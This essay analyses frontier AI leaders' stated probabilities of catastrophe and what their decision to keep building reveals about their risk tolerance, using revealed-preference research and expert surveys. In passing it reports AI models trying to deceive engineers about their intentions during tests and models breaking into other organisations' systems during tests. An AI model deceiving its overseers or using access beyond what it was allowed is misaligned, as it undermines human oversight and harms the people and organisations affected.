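# AI leaders' stated probabilities of catastrophe and the risk they accept by continuing to build

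## Stated probabilities, risk tolerance, and how conduct can reveal it

The few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, are known as frontier AI companies. Several of their leaders have continued to build AI while saying publicly that it could end in disaster for humanity, and some have given a percentage probability.

At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. As Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported, Amodei said "I really hate that term" and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Anthropic kept building, and a year later, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it was weeks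 away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

At face value, someone who believes there is a one-in-four chance of something terrible and keeps building AI is willing to run that risk for themselves and everyone else. Whether that reading is right depends on what the number means and how much an observer can infer from their decision to continue.

### What the terms mean

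A p(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates also differ in the period they cover and the conditions they assume, such as whether someone first builds AI far more capable than people. Amodei's "really, really badly" is compatible with most of these readings. There is no scientific way to calculate the odds, so a p(doom) is a statement of belief. It is still relevant to risk tolerance, because what a person is willing to risk depends on the danger as they see it, even if they see it wrongly.

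The narrower term "existential catastrophe" means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. If an AI-designed virus caused a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, that would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered. Some p(doom) figures may include such an event, while others leave it out.

Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a person, company or society is willing to accept for a given benefit. It changes with the benefit, so a patient with a dangerous tumour will accept an operation that a healthy person would be foolish to undergo. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers write down their tolerance, as established high-risk industries do. Ideally, they would express it as a probability multiplied by a severity per unit of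 time, such as less than a certain chance per year of a certain amount of economic damage. If the severity can't be measured, a developer could describe a scenario, such as an AI model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure, and give it a yearly probability.

By that standard, a p(doom) alone is incomplete, since it usually lacks a definite harm and a period. The period makes a large difference. If the yearly risk is constant, a 25% total risk works out to about 2.8% a year over ten years, but just under 1% a year over thirty.

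In 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that set its risk tolerance explicitly in this way. Developers instead set it implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders mostly cannot work it out from those safeguards. That leaves two kinds of evidence. Stated tolerance is the level of risk people report when asked, for example in a survey, and revealed tolerance is the level an observer infers from what they do.

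### Two ways of finding out what risk people accept

Both approaches are much older than the debate about AI. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in the journal *Science*. Starr tried to infer society's risk tolerance from the risks it already bore. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write that he assumed trial and error had brought society to an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, accident statistics show which trade-offs people find acceptable.

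Starr used two sets of data. One compared accident rates in mining with miners' wages. The other compared the risk of death from various common activities with the estimated benefit of each per person, plotting voluntary and involuntary activities on separate curves. Starr valued electric power, for instance, at about $1,000 per person, based on an estimate of the national income that would be lost without it.

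Starr's best-known result is that, for the same benefit, the public seemed willing to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous, and that people seem to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. For nearly everyone alive, the risk of an AI catastrophe is involuntary, because it is imposed on them rather than chosen.

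Starr's exact figures did not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed his data and pointed out that most of a miner's wage pays for the work and only a little for the danger. Once they subtracted $2 an hour for basic labour, risk rose roughly in line with the extra pay, rather than with the cube of the wage. For the voluntary activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily, without estimating a benefit. Without that point, the exponent was about six. The refitted curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk, and Otway and Cohen considered any such number speculative. They did agree that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to matter a good deal to people. Starr's finding that people accept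 greater risks from voluntary activities is therefore better supported than his factor of 1,000.

Otway and Cohen also criticized the method more generally. Starr used accident records, which show how dangerous an activity was, but people decide based on how dangerous they think it is, often with poor information. Starr had no data on those beliefs. For AI, there are no past existential catastrophes to count, but some of the leaders making the decisions have said how dangerous they think it is.

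In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues instead asked people directly which risks they found acceptable, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. Each considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants scored the items by their benefit to society and others by the risk of dying, in both cases giving the lowest item a 10 and scoring the rest relative to it. Everyone then judged whether the current risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it could change. The instructions defined an acceptable level as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth what people would have to give up for it. Finally, participants rated every item on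 nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once.

Participants said the activity should be safer in half of their judgments, found the risk acceptable in 40%, and thought it could be higher in 10%. The current risk they perceived bore little relation to perceived benefit. The level of risk they called acceptable rose with benefit, but not strongly. The correlation was 0.42 among those who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits. This gave some support to Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk from more useful activities.

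The nine qualities reduced to two broad ones, dread and unknown risk. Dread is high for risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risk is high for dangers that are new, delayed, or poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed to them. Later work by the same group found that dread was the more important of the two, and that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they want. The AI catastrophes that company leaders describe would presumably rank high on both.

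Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online. The rankings of the 30 items by risk and by benefit had hardly changed in 35 years (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.91), but judgments of acceptability had changed a great deal. Participants now judged that an activity should be safer in only about 26% of cases, and that its risk was acceptable in 66%. The researchers suspect this is mainly because many of the activities had become safer, although the new sample was also more diverse than the old one.

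The link between benefit and acceptable risk did not reappear. Participants who had scored risks gave motor vehicles a 50 and wanted them almost eight times safer, which puts the acceptable level at about 6. The same people gave handguns 77, the highest risk score on the list, but on average wanted almost no reduction in risk. Averages can hide disagreement, and agreement on this question was low. Survey answers of this kind are good evidence of which risks worry people most, but much weaker evidence of exactly how much risk they will accept.

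The standard objection to Starr's approach is that people put up with risks they don't endorse. Someone may drive to work on a road she considers too dangerous because she has no other way to get there. If society had reached an optimum, the 1978 participants should have been broadly content with the risks around them, but for half of the items they were not. Slovic and colleagues conclude that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risks and benefits.

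Direct questions have a weakness too, because an answer has no consequences for the person giving it. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a study of what attitude to risk AI agents should have, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) review the methods for measuring such attitudes and conclude that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones. A person's conduct is therefore useful evidence of their risk tolerance, provided that they had a real alternative.

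### From a stated probability to an accepted risk

Applied to AI leaders, the revealed-preference argument is that someone who believes building advanced AI brings a probability *p* of catastrophe, and builds it, accepts a risk of at least *p*. Their risk tolerance could be much higher than *p*, since a person who builds at 25% might also have built at 40%.

The inference does not explain why the person accepts the risk. Let *G* be how much better success would be than not building, and *L* how much worse catastrophe would be. A person who simply weighs outcomes by their probability will build if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. At *p* = 25%, the gain from success must be more than a third as large as the loss from catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might think the gain is that large. But people also differ in their attitude to risk itself. Clatterbuck and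 colleagues imagine two diners who both rate a fashionable restaurant at more than twice the value of a mediocre one, and who both put their chance of getting a table at 50%. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre place, although they differ only in their attitude to risk.

Two executives who both keep building despite estimating a 25% chance of catastrophe may have different reasons. One may expect enormous benefits, while the other may worry less than most people about the worst case. Their conduct alone doesn't reveal which reason each has, but it can still show that each accepts the risk for the benefit he expects, which is all that risk tolerance means here.

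Even this modest conclusion depends on four assumptions: that the speaker believes the number, that it measures the risk that building creates, that stopping would lower that risk, and that the speaker decides what the company does. Each can be tested against existing evidence.

Many people doubt that these warnings are sincere. When Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned of the danger in a post in September 2026, some observers called it a blunder and others, Axios reported, called it a "calculated dose of fear marketing" ahead of the share sale. If leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, then by continuing to build they have shown a willingness to accept less risk than the published number suggests. They may instead understate it to avoid alarming investors or regulators, which would mean they accept more. Useful evidence of whether the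 stated numbers are sincere includes what leaders wrote before they had anything to sell, anonymous surveys of researchers, and the reasons people give when they resign.

Whether a stated probability measures the risk that building creates depends largely on how the question was worded. Amodei's 25% was about how the future of AI will go, which includes the models of every company and country and whatever criminals or governments do with them. An executive could put the chance of catastrophe from AI overall at 25% and the chance of catastrophe from their own company's product much lower. Interpreting a public estimate therefore requires knowing the question that prompted it.

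The assumption that company leaders are most likely to reject is that stopping would lower the risk. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, Amodei described humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". If powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, the relevant quantity is the counterfactual risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if one company builds minus the probability if it stops and everyone else responds as they would. If, for example, the probability were 25% with Anthropic in the race and 24% without it, the decision to build would reveal a willingness to add only one percentage point of risk. This is the same objection that was made to Starr, with the executive in place of the driver on the dangerous road. It is less convincing from executives because they are helping to create the danger, and how far it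 excuses them depends on how rivals and governments would respond if one company stopped.

Last, the speaker has to be someone who decides whether to build. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% and stays in the job has made a choice about that job, but other people decide whether to train the next model. The assumption is safer for a chief executive, although Axios describes the leading companies as under pressure from shareholders and investors to build fast. Spending, product releases and written safety policies are useful because they show what a company has decided, whatever any one person in it believes.

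## What AI leaders have said, and what each number measures

Dario Amodei and xAI founder Elon Musk have given a percentage for the chance of catastrophe. The other two heads of the four frontier companies named earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have mostly described the danger in words. Many of the other well-known numbers come from researchers.

Altman's statements have changed considerably. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", according to a collection of leaders' statements by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Taken literally, that is a probability above 50%. But he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, and *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone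 Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, treats the remark as a quip. By 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". Hassabis has compared AI to nuclear energy and said it could be "terribly destructive".

In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle that the chance that AI wipes out humanity is "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

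On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said he was optimistic although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios reported that Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10%. Some reports wrongly attribute that number to Pichai.

Musk told American senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". At a summit in Saudi Arabia the next year, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". Axios reports the 20% figure as the risk that AI could destroy the world, which is a narrower outcome than AI going bad.

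Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), was much more precise in his September 2026 post supporting a colleague who had just resigned. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post correctly but restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. Spreading the same 10% over about four years instead of ten more than doubles the yearly risk.

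Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, has defined his numbers most carefully. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes two of them from 2023, each for a different event. His recent statements are more urgent but contain no percentages. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

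The table gives the main statements. A dash means the speaker named no period or condition in the quoted words. *Inside Anthropic*, the source for Amodei's 2026 answer, is an episode of Bloomberg's interview programme *The Circuit*.

| Speaker and role | Date | Figure or wording | Event | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | By October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | – | – | If Anyone Builds It |
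| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | Did not dispute 10–25% | "Civilizational collapse" (the interviewer's phrase) | – | – | *Inside Anthropic* |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | September 2023 | "Above zero" | AI kills everyone | – | – | Future of Life Institute |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | – | – | Future of Life Institute |
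| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 | "Probably, most likely" | "The end of the world" | – | – | Future of Life Institute |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | 2025 | "Could also be terribly destructive" | Unspecified | – | – | Future of Life Institute |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Someone builds such AI, and does it badly | If Anyone Builds It |
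| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "Not zero" | Human extinction | – | – | Royle |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | June 2025 | "Actually pretty high" | P(doom) scenarios | – | Before humanity responds | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, formerly at Google | 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | – | – | If Anyone Builds It |
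| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | P(doom) | – | – | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | – | Shendruk |
| Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | Someone builds AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | Within ten years of powerful AI | Same | If Anyone Builds It |
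| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "I expect" | Permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | – | Someone builds superintelligence without better alignment | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years | – | Forbes Australia |

Legg's interviewer asked him about the consequences of "badly done AI". The longer quotation on the If Anyone Builds It website includes that condition, but the essay on the same site omits it and presents his answer as his probability of extinction soon after human-level AI. Legg gave this answer fifteen years ago, and he added at the time that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

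### The meaning of Amodei's 25%

Amodei's number matters most here because he decides what a leading company builds and has repeated roughly the same estimate for years. The 10–25% range was circulating by October 2023, the date of a social media post listed on the PrivacyTools wiki. Axios reported after the September 2025 interview that he had given 25% before, but didn't mention the lower end. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg put the full range to him in June 2026, he didn't correct it. The 25% therefore looks like the top of an old range rather than a new, gloomier forecast.

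The event Amodei was estimating is harder to identify, partly because Axios described its question in two ways. Its article explains p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". According to the caption on its video clip, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, the interviewer, Jim VandeHei, asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei answered in his own words, about things going badly or well.

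Journalists have supplied their own meanings for his estimates. Royle takes "the future" in his answer to mean "our existence". An earlier Axios column had presented his 10–25% as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". TechRadar reads the answer more broadly, as covering misuse, runaway AI and threats to the systems society depends on. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* links the number to job losses and security risks in its headline.

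Amodei's other statements support a broad reading, though not one as broad as Windows Central's. In 2023 he spoke of the scale of human civilization, which covers more than extinction. In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's collection, he said Anthropic's main worries were misuse and AI acting on its own, in ways that could threaten "the lives of millions of people", a disaster from which humanity could recover. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on AI's Adolescence* (2026) summarises, covers five kinds of danger: AI systems that turn against people, individuals who use AI for mass destruction, states or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. Only some of these could plausibly end in extinction; a government that used AI to make its rule permanent, for example,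 might leave nearly everyone alive.

Harm to jobs probably doesn't count towards Amodei's 25% by itself. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reported that in the same September 2025 interview he repeated his warning about white-collar work, adding that nobody could be sure of the outcome. Elsewhere he has said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. By June 2026 he was saying of the disruption, "It's going to be big", in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the extended version of the Bloomberg interview. If that disruption were enough for things to go "really, really badly", 25% would be a strangely low estimate. Mass unemployment more likely counts only if it leads to something worse, such as political collapse.

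His 25% and 75% add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is neither terrible nor wonderful. Yet he also thinks AI could bring very fast growth together with high unemployment and inequality, which fits neither description well. He seems to have been dividing the future roughly in two, so his number should be treated as equally rough.

Amodei gives his fullest account of where the risk comes from in *Inside Anthropic*. Chang asked whether something Anthropic built might cause the collapse. "I certainly hope not", he replied, and he traced the probability to the technology itself, the existence of many countries, and the many companies that already compete or would spring up to fill a gap. This is direct evidence that his estimate covers AI worldwide, as its wording had suggested. He then compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals but still can't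 promise that its planes will never crash. Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. "That's right. 25% is too high", Amodei said, adding that the goal was to make the probability much lower.

When an interviewer put the risk to him in those terms, he called it unacceptable, but he continued to build AI. According to the summary of the extended interview, he believes Anthropic lowers the probability of catastrophe more than it raises it. If he is right, his conduct and his answer are consistent, because he would be working to reduce a risk he mostly attributes to others.

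Because the 25% covers more than extinction, it is also weaker evidence of how much extinction risk he would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that it consisted of a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a 10% chance of disasters from which humanity would recover. Someone who built AI on those beliefs would be accepting a 5% risk of extinction and a 15% risk of existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and permanent dictatorship. Many other breakdowns would also fit the 25%, and none of these answers contains one. The 25% is therefore only an upper limit on the probability of extinction he had in mind.

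### Different events, periods and assumptions

Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much the choice of event matters. For the same technology and the same ten-year period, he gave a 20% probability that most humans die and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future. A reporter could truthfully give either as his p(doom). Lists that put everyone's number in one column hide this difference. The *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development, warns that some speakers may include in their estimates social collapse after a cyberattack, or a new biological weapon that kills much of the population.

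The periods vary just as widely. Royle reports that Hinton has given a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that on another occasion he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. If the risk were the same every year, the first estimate would come to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year and the second to about 1.1%. Hubinger's 10% over a decade comes to slightly more than 1% a year, almost the same as Hinton's second estimate, although his stated probability is half as large.

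A constant yearly risk is only a rough way to compare these estimates, because most of the speakers expect the danger to depend on how capable AI becomes. Legg and Christiano dealt with this by measuring time from when someone builds AI of a certain ability. Their estimates therefore don't indicate when a catastrophe might happen, and comparing them with Hubinger's requires a forecast of when such AI will arrive. If Hubinger thought there was a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and no chance of extinction without it, his 10% would imply a 20% chance of extinction once superintelligence existed. A company deciding whether to build superintelligence needs the second number, because an estimate that includes futures in which nobody builds it will make the company's choice look safer than the speaker believes it to be.

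The speakers may differ most in what they expect people to do about the danger. Pichai explicitly argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. He can therefore call the underlying risk "pretty high" and still be an optimist, because he expects governments, companies and the public to respond. The argument has some force, since people do take more care when a threat is obvious, but the threat has to become obvious in time. Axios notes that engineers have repeatedly found AI models trying to deceive people about their intentions during tests.

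Other speakers make different assumptions. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, explains in the group's list that the 60% chance he gives of avoiding doom "consists largely of" the possibility that the world will pause AI development. Christiano, in his September 2026 statement, assumes that safety research has not advanced enough. It is unclear whether Amodei's 25% already allows for everything Anthropic and others will do, or is the current risk, which he hopes that work will reduce. If it already allows for that work, he expects the world to bear a 25% risk in exchange for AI; if not, he may believe, as he builds it, that the final risk will be much smaller.

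If Anyone Builds It objects to single numbers for a related reason. One person might have a high p(doom) because he thinks the world cannot prevent a disaster, and another because he thinks the world could prevent it but won't. The website's answer is to give several probabilities, each assuming a different choice by society. This would also help in judging risk tolerance. An executive who put the danger at 25% under the current race and 2% under an international agreement would be describing a mostly avoidable risk, and one could ask what he was doing to bring the agreement about.

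Hinton gave two estimates in the same 2024 conversation. "More than 50 percent" was his own impression of the arguments, and 10–20% was his estimate after taking other people's opinions into account. The lower figure is the better guide to how he would act if he gives weight to those who disagree with him, and it is the one he usually states in public.

### Whether numbers without data can show anything

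Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", an objection that applies to all these figures, however carefully defined. Weather forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a hundred years of aviation. There is no such record for extinction by AI, and no agreed method for estimating its probability. She thinks averaging many guesses, as surveys of experts do, doesn't help because it only combines baseless numbers into one. She argues that people believe the estimate because of the speaker's reputation, and that the percent sign makes it sound like a measurement.

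Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess". Ibrahim declined to go beyond "not zero" for the same reason. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the danger is very small, also says that any number is a wild guess, according to Axios, but he still ranks an AI catastrophe as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

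The objection is a sound argument against treating 10% or 25% as a measured fact, but it doesn't show that the true risk is low, since a confident estimate of zero would have no better data behind it. Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake fraud. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the estimates are right.

We can judge the speakers' choices by their stated numbers as long as the numbers are sincere, even if they are wrong. A father who believes his car's brakes have a one-in-four chance of failing, and drives his children to school anyway, has taken that risk with them, even if a mechanic would have found nothing wrong with the brakes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly grants that AI researchers' numbers are guesses and may be nonsense, but says it is remarkable that they so calmly expect their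 own work to carry a substantial chance of killing enormous numbers of people.

This reply works only if the number describes a belief that the speaker would act on. Axios writes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Someone who says 10% may mean only that the danger is too serious to dismiss. In 2023, Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, accepted a range of more than 10% and less than 90%, which excludes little except confidence in either outcome. When estimates are this vague, it is more cautious to use the bottom of the range. For Amodei, that means a belief that the world's AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a civilization-scale catastrophe.

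The method also puts more pressure on people who give numbers than on those who don't. Ibrahim's "not zero" could mean one in a million or one in three, so an observer can infer almost nothing from it about how much risk she accepts. Altman and Hassabis may think the danger is much smaller than Amodei does, or they may think it is just as large and be willing to accept more risk. Their reluctance to give a percentage is not evidence that they are more cautious.

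## Whether the warnings are sincere: early writings, anonymous surveys and resignations

If an executive doesn't believe the probability of catastrophe he states, we can't learn from it how much risk he would accept. Many critics of the AI companies suspect that the warnings are insincere, and that they help to sell the technology or distract from the damage it already does.

### The case that the warnings are marketing

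The simplest argument that the warnings are a sales pitch is that a product capable of ending the human race must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors want to own powerful things. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes this case, noting that years of such talk have not hurt business. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the milder claim that the warnings can double as a sales pitch, which leaves open whether the people giving them are sincere.

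Other critics think the warnings are meant to distract. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for slower AI development within about a week. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way for the companies to avoid answering for known harms, and that the people getting rich from AI will probably also profit from investment in making it safe. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) goes further and describes the threat as a tool for misdirecting both opposition and regulation.

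Lennard says her argument holds whatever the executives believe. That makes it hard to refute, but it can also be entirely right without affecting the question of risk tolerance. A surgeon paid for each operation may sincerely think a patient needs surgery. The fee is a reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the surgeon is lying.

The commercial motive is also less clear than it looks. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Fear can lead to regulation as well as investment. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, concludes that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

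If warning of extinction were a reliable way to make money, more technology companies would probably do it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written two years after the release of ChatGPT, reviewed statements by the heads of the largest ones and found that most had dismissed or avoided the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion over those two years without the help of extinction warnings.

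This is good evidence against an industry-wide strategy, but weaker evidence about the frontier AI companies. Nvidia sells chips that customers already want, whereas a young laboratory has to persuade investors to fund years of research before it makes a profit, so it has more to gain from a story about unlimited power.

### What people said before they had products

Fear of AI is much older than the companies now building it. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, and that Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI safety researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the theory that such warnings are a corporate publicity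 stunt is "demonstrably false", since researchers had held these concerns for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The history shows that the companies did not invent the danger to promote their products. It doesn't show that a particular executive believes in the danger, because anyone can borrow an old idea. An executive's own early writing is better evidence of belief. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to promote, but he was not wholly disinterested, since he would soon be recruiting people to a laboratory that presented itself as the safe way to build such a machine.

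Altman's later statements are harder to explain as marketing, because a company that depended on fear to raise money would have had little reason to tone down its warnings just as it was raising the most. Obsolete documents that Altman sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence doesn't mention extinction. Amodei also changed his emphasis in 2024, with a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be. Obsolete attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that the two men may have changed their minds.

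By September 2026 both men were issuing warnings again, but the timing doesn't favour either sincerity or marketing as the explanation. Anthropic was weeks from its share sale, which fits the marketing theory. Both companies had also disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which would give a sincere person reason to speak up.

Two second-hand accounts, the first of them anonymous, describe what leaders say in private. An employee of one of the companies told *Obsolete* that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off the September debate, made a stronger claim in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their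 words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, the public statements understate what some leaders believe.

Krueger conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Even then, they would knowingly be accepting some risk. If Amodei's real estimate were 5% rather than 25%, the simple weighing of outcomes described earlier would favor building as long as the gain from success were more than one-nineteenth of the loss from catastrophe, rather than more than a third. The risk would be much smaller, but everyone's future would still be at stake. His decision to build would still be evidence of his tolerance for catastrophe unless he thought the danger was negligible.

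A person can also believe in the danger and not mind it. Several sources have told journalists that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could replace humanity and sees this as the next step in evolution. He reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". Krueger told the committee that others in the industry hold the same view. People who hold it could sincerely give a high p(doom) without considering the outcome much of a loss, so their willingness to build AI is little evidence of how much risk they would take with something they valued.

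### What researchers say when their names are not attached

Researchers who answer a survey anonymously can't use their answers to impress investors. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest such survey of its time. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the response rate as 15%. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

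AI Impacts randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Everyone also got a separate question about extremely bad outcomes, with extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other. On the version limited to the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4%, far above the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

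Worried people may have been more likely to reply, so AI Impacts looked separately at participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit at the alarming questions. The medians were at least 5% among both academic and industry researchers, so the concern isn't confined to people whose employers sell AI. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often but gave higher probabilities of disaster.

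A more serious problem is that respondents may not mean 5% literally. Someone who rarely thinks in probabilities may write it to mean "small", when a careful estimate would have been one in ten thousand. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough guesses. Even rough guesses are enough to refute the idea that the only people in the field who believe the warnings are those selling the technology. The 2016 survey, years before ChatGPT, found the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes as the 2023 survey.

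These results are old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the FAQ.

The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on AI safety and other existential risks, ran a much smaller survey of attendees in February 2026. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to have their answers made public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

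The organisers acknowledged that they had chosen these participants from a group that already takes the danger seriously. People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it. One critic complained that the summit had drawn its guests from a particular circle, given them essays by that circle's most prominent members, and then presented their answers as the view of the field's leaders. One organiser replied that many participants had probably completed the survey before reading the essays. The participants also disagreed about the question. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

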